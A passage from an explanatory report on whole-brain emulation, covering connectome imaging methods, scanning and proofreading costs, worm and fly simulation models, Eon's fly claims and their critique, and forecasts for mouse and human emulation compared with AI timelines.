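PRISM is easier to scale if light microscopes can do the imaging. LICONN, another method from 2025, shows that light microscope images can be used to trace neurons in dense tissue. It swells mouse brain tissue about 16-fold, so that an ordinary laboratory microscope can resolve details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Imaging 0.001 cubic millimetres took 6.5 hours, and the tracing was about as accurate as in the best electron microscope projects, though people still had to proofread it. LICONN can also show particular proteins in the same images, which adds some of the molecular annotation that H01 and MICrONS lack.

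At LICONN's speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 100 microscope-years in the Wellcome plan. But LICONN's microscopes are far cheaper, and faster ones exist. ExA-SPIM, which costs $175,000–250,000, collects 946 million voxels a second. If it could image LICONN's voxels at that rate, one microscope would finish a mouse brain in about seven years per colour, and 20 would take about four months. So far it has imaged whole mouse brains only at a resolution far too coarse to trace every axon. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, but expanding a mouse brain 16-fold in every direction would produce about two litres of gel, which technicians would have to prepare in pieces and stain evenly throughout.

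X-rays could reduce cutting, because they pass through tissue several millimetres thick. One technique has imaged a block of 0.06 cubic millimetres at a resolution finer than 100 nanometres, which is not sharp enough for the thinnest axons. Another has resolved single synapses, at better than 40 nanometres, but is too slow for a whole brain. Both need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on these machines.

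| Approach | Volume shown | Fraction of a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (MICrONS) | about 1 mm³ | 1/500 |
| Faster proofreading, reported by Macrina | 0.1 mm³ | 1/5,000 |
| X-rays, below 100 nanometres | 0.06 mm³ | about 1/8,000 |
| PRISM | 0.01 mm³ | 1/50,000 |
| LICONN | 0.001 mm³ | 1/500,000 |

The methods that could bring the largest savings are the furthest from ready. Payne's five-year timeline therefore looks much less likely than Wellcome's 10 to 15 years, even though PATHFINDER has since made Wellcome's proofreading estimate look too high.

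### Ten cubic millimetres first

John Ngai, who directs the brain research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Simons Foundation (2021) that scientists would need at least five more years of technical progress before they could start on a mouse connectome. In 2023 the NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year programme that divides $150 million among 11 projects to develop the tools. According to Schons, the aim is to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

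The best-known project is a $33 million collaboration led by Harvard, with Google Research among its partners. It aims to image, reconstruct and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, one fiftieth of the brain, which should produce about 25 petabytes of data. Google Research compares it to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while improving the methods needed for the rest. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, a whole brain would cost about $1.7 billion. A larger project might cost less per cubic millimetre, but only if the team can proofread all 10 cubic millimetres on its present budget.

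Changes in the NIH's funding priorities seem to have affected the project in early 2025. That September, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support. The project's status in late 2026 is unclear.

The Allen Institute leads another of the programme's centres, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. The centre plans to use two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a circuit that links the cortex with two deeper structures, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. In Britain, Wellcome awarded funding in 2024 to *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, a project whose stated aim is to map complete vertebrate and mammalian brains.

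Going from 10 cubic millimetres to a whole brain also means cutting many more sections, each much larger. A scientist interviewed for the Science Museum's *the most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* said his team could already image a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere as sharply as the MICrONS volume. But a centimetre of tissue cut at 40 nanometres makes 250,000 sections. At the MICrONS rate of one every 37 seconds, a single machine would take 107 days of continuous cutting, compared with 12 days for MICrONS. Laboratories can divide the brain into slabs first and cut them in parallel, but they must then match up the severed axons wherever two slabs meet.

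## What do the scans imply about when a brain could be emulated?

A human brain has at least 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. The Wellcome plan for the mouse allows 100 microscope-years to scan 500 cubic millimetres. At that speed, a million cubic millimetres, the low end of the human range, would take 200,000 microscope-years, or 20,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a ten-year scan would need about 30,000 microscopes. At the speed MICrONS reached, it would need 250,000.

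At 10 nanometres per voxel, the raw images would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes. One estimate of the world's total digital storage in 2025 is 16 zettabytes, so the images of a single brain would fill about an eighth to a sixth of it.

Recent connectomes of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost would have to fall to a little over $1 per neuron to fit a budget of $100 billion, and to about a cent to fit a budget of $1 billion.

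Better technology could change most of these figures, but not the amount of tissue:

| | Present methods | Better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 150 million person-years, at H01's 3.5 hours per neuron | 7.4 million person-years at PATHFINDER's reported speed |
| Imaging | 200,000 microscope-years | about 14,000, if fast light microscopes can reach the necessary resolution |
| Raw images | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 16–22 exabytes with 128-fold compression |
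| Tissue | at least a million mm³ | no change |

Even at PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human connectome would cost about $150 billion if proofreaders were paid $10 an hour. If proofreading were free, electron microscopy at Wellcome's prices would still cost $400–600 billion. If laboratories can combine LICONN with ExA-SPIM, 14,000 light microscopes costing $2.5–3.5 billion in total could image a human brain in one colour in a year. Producing a human connectome for less than $100 billion therefore depends on almost fully automatic proofreading and a cheaper kind of microscope.

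Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons estimates that a simple human model would need about 20,000 newer chips, which would still spend most of their time moving data. But the Fudan team had no human connectome. They estimated the wiring from brain scans of one of the researchers, in blocks about 26 times the volume of H01, so the model's connections between individual cells are guesses.

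### Information missing from the wiring diagram

Jain and Lichtman, who both work on connectomes, argue that structure alone is insufficient for a simulation. They name several things that modellers also need to know:

- the strength of each synapse, meaning how much effect a signal has on the receiving cell;
- its receptors, since the same chemical can have different effects through different receptors;
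- each neuron's ion channels, the pores in its membrane that determine how readily it fires;
- the action of neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly altering its structure.

The rules of learning, by which synapses change over minutes to weeks, are also missing. A model without them might respond correctly for a while, but it could not form a lasting memory.

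Biologists have had the roundworm's connectome since 1986 but still have no convincing emulation of its 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to model the animal from its ion channels up to its movements. Researchers had measured only a few of those channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. The model worm can crawl, but as of 2018 its neurons drove the body without receiving sensory feedback from it.

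BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added the feedback. Its simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model includes 136 neurons, and its makers could check only five of them against electrical recordings. They could not get the synapse values from the connectome, so they adjusted them until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from real worms.

A 2023 experiment is stronger evidence that wiring is not enough. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the paths predicted from the connectome, partly because neurons also release small signalling proteins, called neuropeptides, that act outside synapses. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

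Still, the worm may be an unusually hard case. It relies heavily on such chemicals, and many of its neurons send graded signals instead of firing. It is also hard to record. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons for a few minutes. So past work on the worm is good evidence that a connectome alone is insufficient, but weaker evidence on whether a connectome with much better recordings would be enough, because nobody has had both.

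### Can researchers infer the rest?

Emulations of a mouse or human brain will have to be built without recordings of every neuron. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse's brain. The largest recordings cover about a million of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. In people, one team recorded 596 neurons during brain surgery on eight patients, for 10 to 20 minutes each. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be feasible to record every neuron in a human brain.

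Jain and Lichtman propose using machine learning to estimate the missing synaptic strengths and cell properties. Researchers would record some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, map all of its wiring, and train a model to find the values that best reproduce the recordings. Software can already infer some cell types and molecules from electron microscope images. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone, and its predictions were accurate on images not used in training. If this works for many proteins, technicians would not have to stain for each one.

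The best demonstration so far comes from the fly's visual system, where wiring plus a known task was enough to recover a good deal of function. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons from partial wiring maps. They set the connection strengths and the cells' electrical properties by training the model to detect movement in film clips. Its neurons came to respond like the corresponding cells in real flies, including cells that prefer one direction of movement. The result depended strongly on having the correct wiring and knowing which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory.

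But most of the brain has no such clearly defined task. Many different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity, so a model can fit the recordings and still be wrong about the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch individual neurons on and off, and they call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. Schons calls this inference speculative and warns that modellers might need hundreds of molecular annotations rather than a few.

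Rules learned in small animals may not transfer to large ones either. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does and is similar from fly to fly, whereas learning has a larger role in mammalian cortex. A larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test, since it is at least a vertebrate. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scanned the same brain. Schons expected its connectome in 2026. If a model built from that wiring could predict the recordings, the case for inference would be much stronger.

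### Has anyone emulated a fly?

The fly is the largest animal with both a complete brain connectome and a working model built on it. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024. It includes more than 127,400 neurons from the first complete map of a female fly's brain. Shiu is a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which describes the work favourably.

Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

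w(i,j) = W × s(j) × n(i,j)

where n is the number of synapses in the connectome, s is +1 or −1 depending on whether neuron *j* is excitatory or inhibitory, and W is a single number for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues inferred s from predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter. They chose W so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals per second would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Every neuron had the same threshold and the same electrical properties.

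The team then activated different taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, W, and shows the wiring contains information about function. But the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the researchers had tuned W on the feeding circuit. The model had no spontaneous activity, gap junctions or learning, so most of the simulated brain stayed silent.

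It also falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum conditions for an emulation. It includes about 91% of the brain's neurons, which meets the threshold in their full report but not the one in their web summary. It also gives every neuron the same properties, so it does not represent the diversity of cell types.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which performed several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model that Eon released builds on the one from 2024, and the company had not released the link to the body, which is the new part. The female map covers only the brain, and the circuits that turn the brain's commands into leg movements are in the nerve cord, so Eon must have used something else in their place. Other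 researchers have trained artificial neural networks to make a simulated fly walk and fly realistically without a connectome, so realistic movement is weak evidence that the brain model is producing the behaviour.

The male fly map includes the nerve cord. After *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) publicised it on 3 September, programmers began connecting it to games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that they had it playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Others used it for *Minecraft*, a robot and *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music.

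Mineault looked into how these demonstrations worked:

| Model | What drove the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | activity spreading through the wiring from chosen sensory neurons, with no body |
| Eon, March 2026 | the same kind of brain model, plus an unreleased link to a simulated body |
| *Beat Saber* fly, September 2026 | heavy training on one music track, with little use of vision |
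| Some other September demonstrations | a flexible controller trained on top of the connectome, or training of the connectome model itself |

The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it could not play other tracks. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in projects that trained a controller on top of it, because a flexible enough controller can learn the game whatever network is underneath it. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses through the wiring to movement. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies" and that getting such a loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

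Eon does not appear to have answered Mineault publicly. It could release the code that links the brain to the body, so that others could scramble the wiring and see whether the fly still behaves the same way. If it walked just as well with scrambled wiring, its walking would not depend on the connectome.

### The forecasts

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its announcement, or by about March 2028. Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, expects it to take much longer, as does the Allen Institute:

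| Forecast | Fly or zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon, March 2026 | fly already done, by its own account | by about March 2028 | long-term goal |
| Schons, 2026 | in 3–8 years | 2030s, for about $1 billion | late 2040s, for tens of billions |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | in 3–8 years | no date | a few decades away |

The last two forecasts are not independent, because the Allen Institute's article is about the same report, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote. Schons's dates for mice and humans assume that emulation first succeeds in a smaller brain. Given the margins of error, a mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The human budget looks low, because Schons separately estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. Schons expects the first emulations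 to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any particular person's memories.

Eon's date is very hard to reconcile with the state of mouse connectomics. The largest map covers a five-hundredth of the brain, and imaging the whole brain in a year would take 100 electron microscopes running at the speed Wellcome assumed. Eon could still build a model the size of a mouse brain without a connectome. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex by placing connections wherever computer-generated axons and dendrites came close enough. Critics objected that this made the wiring only statistically realistic. A model of 70 million neurons built that way might run by 2028, but it would simulate a typical mouse brain rather than emulate a real one.

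Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest estimates in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

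These forecasts can change quickly. Before this update, even the most bullish member of the group gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The change rests largely on an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But even if the group's forecast is ten years too early, such AI would still arrive about a decade before Schons's date for a human emulation. Only a long pause or stall in AI development, or a very large error in Schons's forecast, would put human emulation first.

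### Could advanced AI speed up the scanning?

If AI researchers arrive in 2027, they might also bring emulation sooner. Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in some steps but doubts that the whole process would speed up as much, because the main bottlenecks involve handling physical tissue.

The software steps are aligning the images, tracing the cells, proofreading, and fitting models to recordings. AI could plausibly make all of these fast and cheap, which would eliminate the millions of person-years of proofreading. It could also help design experiments and find ways to infer missing information from less data.

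Better software would not eliminate the time needed for staining and expansion. One expansion method takes four to five days for slices less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Laboratories can process many slices at once, but 16-fold expansion in each dimension would turn a litre of brain into about 4,000 litres of gel. For electron microscopy, cutting the same litre into sections one centimetre square and 40 nanometres thick would produce 250 million sections. At the MICrONS rate, this would take nearly 300 machine-years. A few hundred machines could feasibly do the work, provided they can run without people watching for torn sections.

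Imaging a human brain would take far more machine time, about 200,000 microscope-years with today's electron microscopes, which are slowed by sample changes and other interruptions. If they could run at top speed all the time, it would take about 9,000. Better robots could recover some of the lost time, and AI might design faster microscopes, but factories would still have to build thousands of them.

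Steps that depend on living animals and on trial and error are the hardest to shorten. An experiment on how synapses change over a month takes a month. Researchers would also want to emulate a mouse successfully before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain. If they later found they had not stained for an essential protein, they could not recover the missing information.

Even if building the microscopes, testing the whole process on mice and scanning a human brain each took only a year, a human emulation would arrive at least three years after the AI that made it possible. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, it could arrive in the early 2030s instead of the late 2040s, but only if someone paid for the microscopes and the AI could work out from dead tissue how the living brain behaved.
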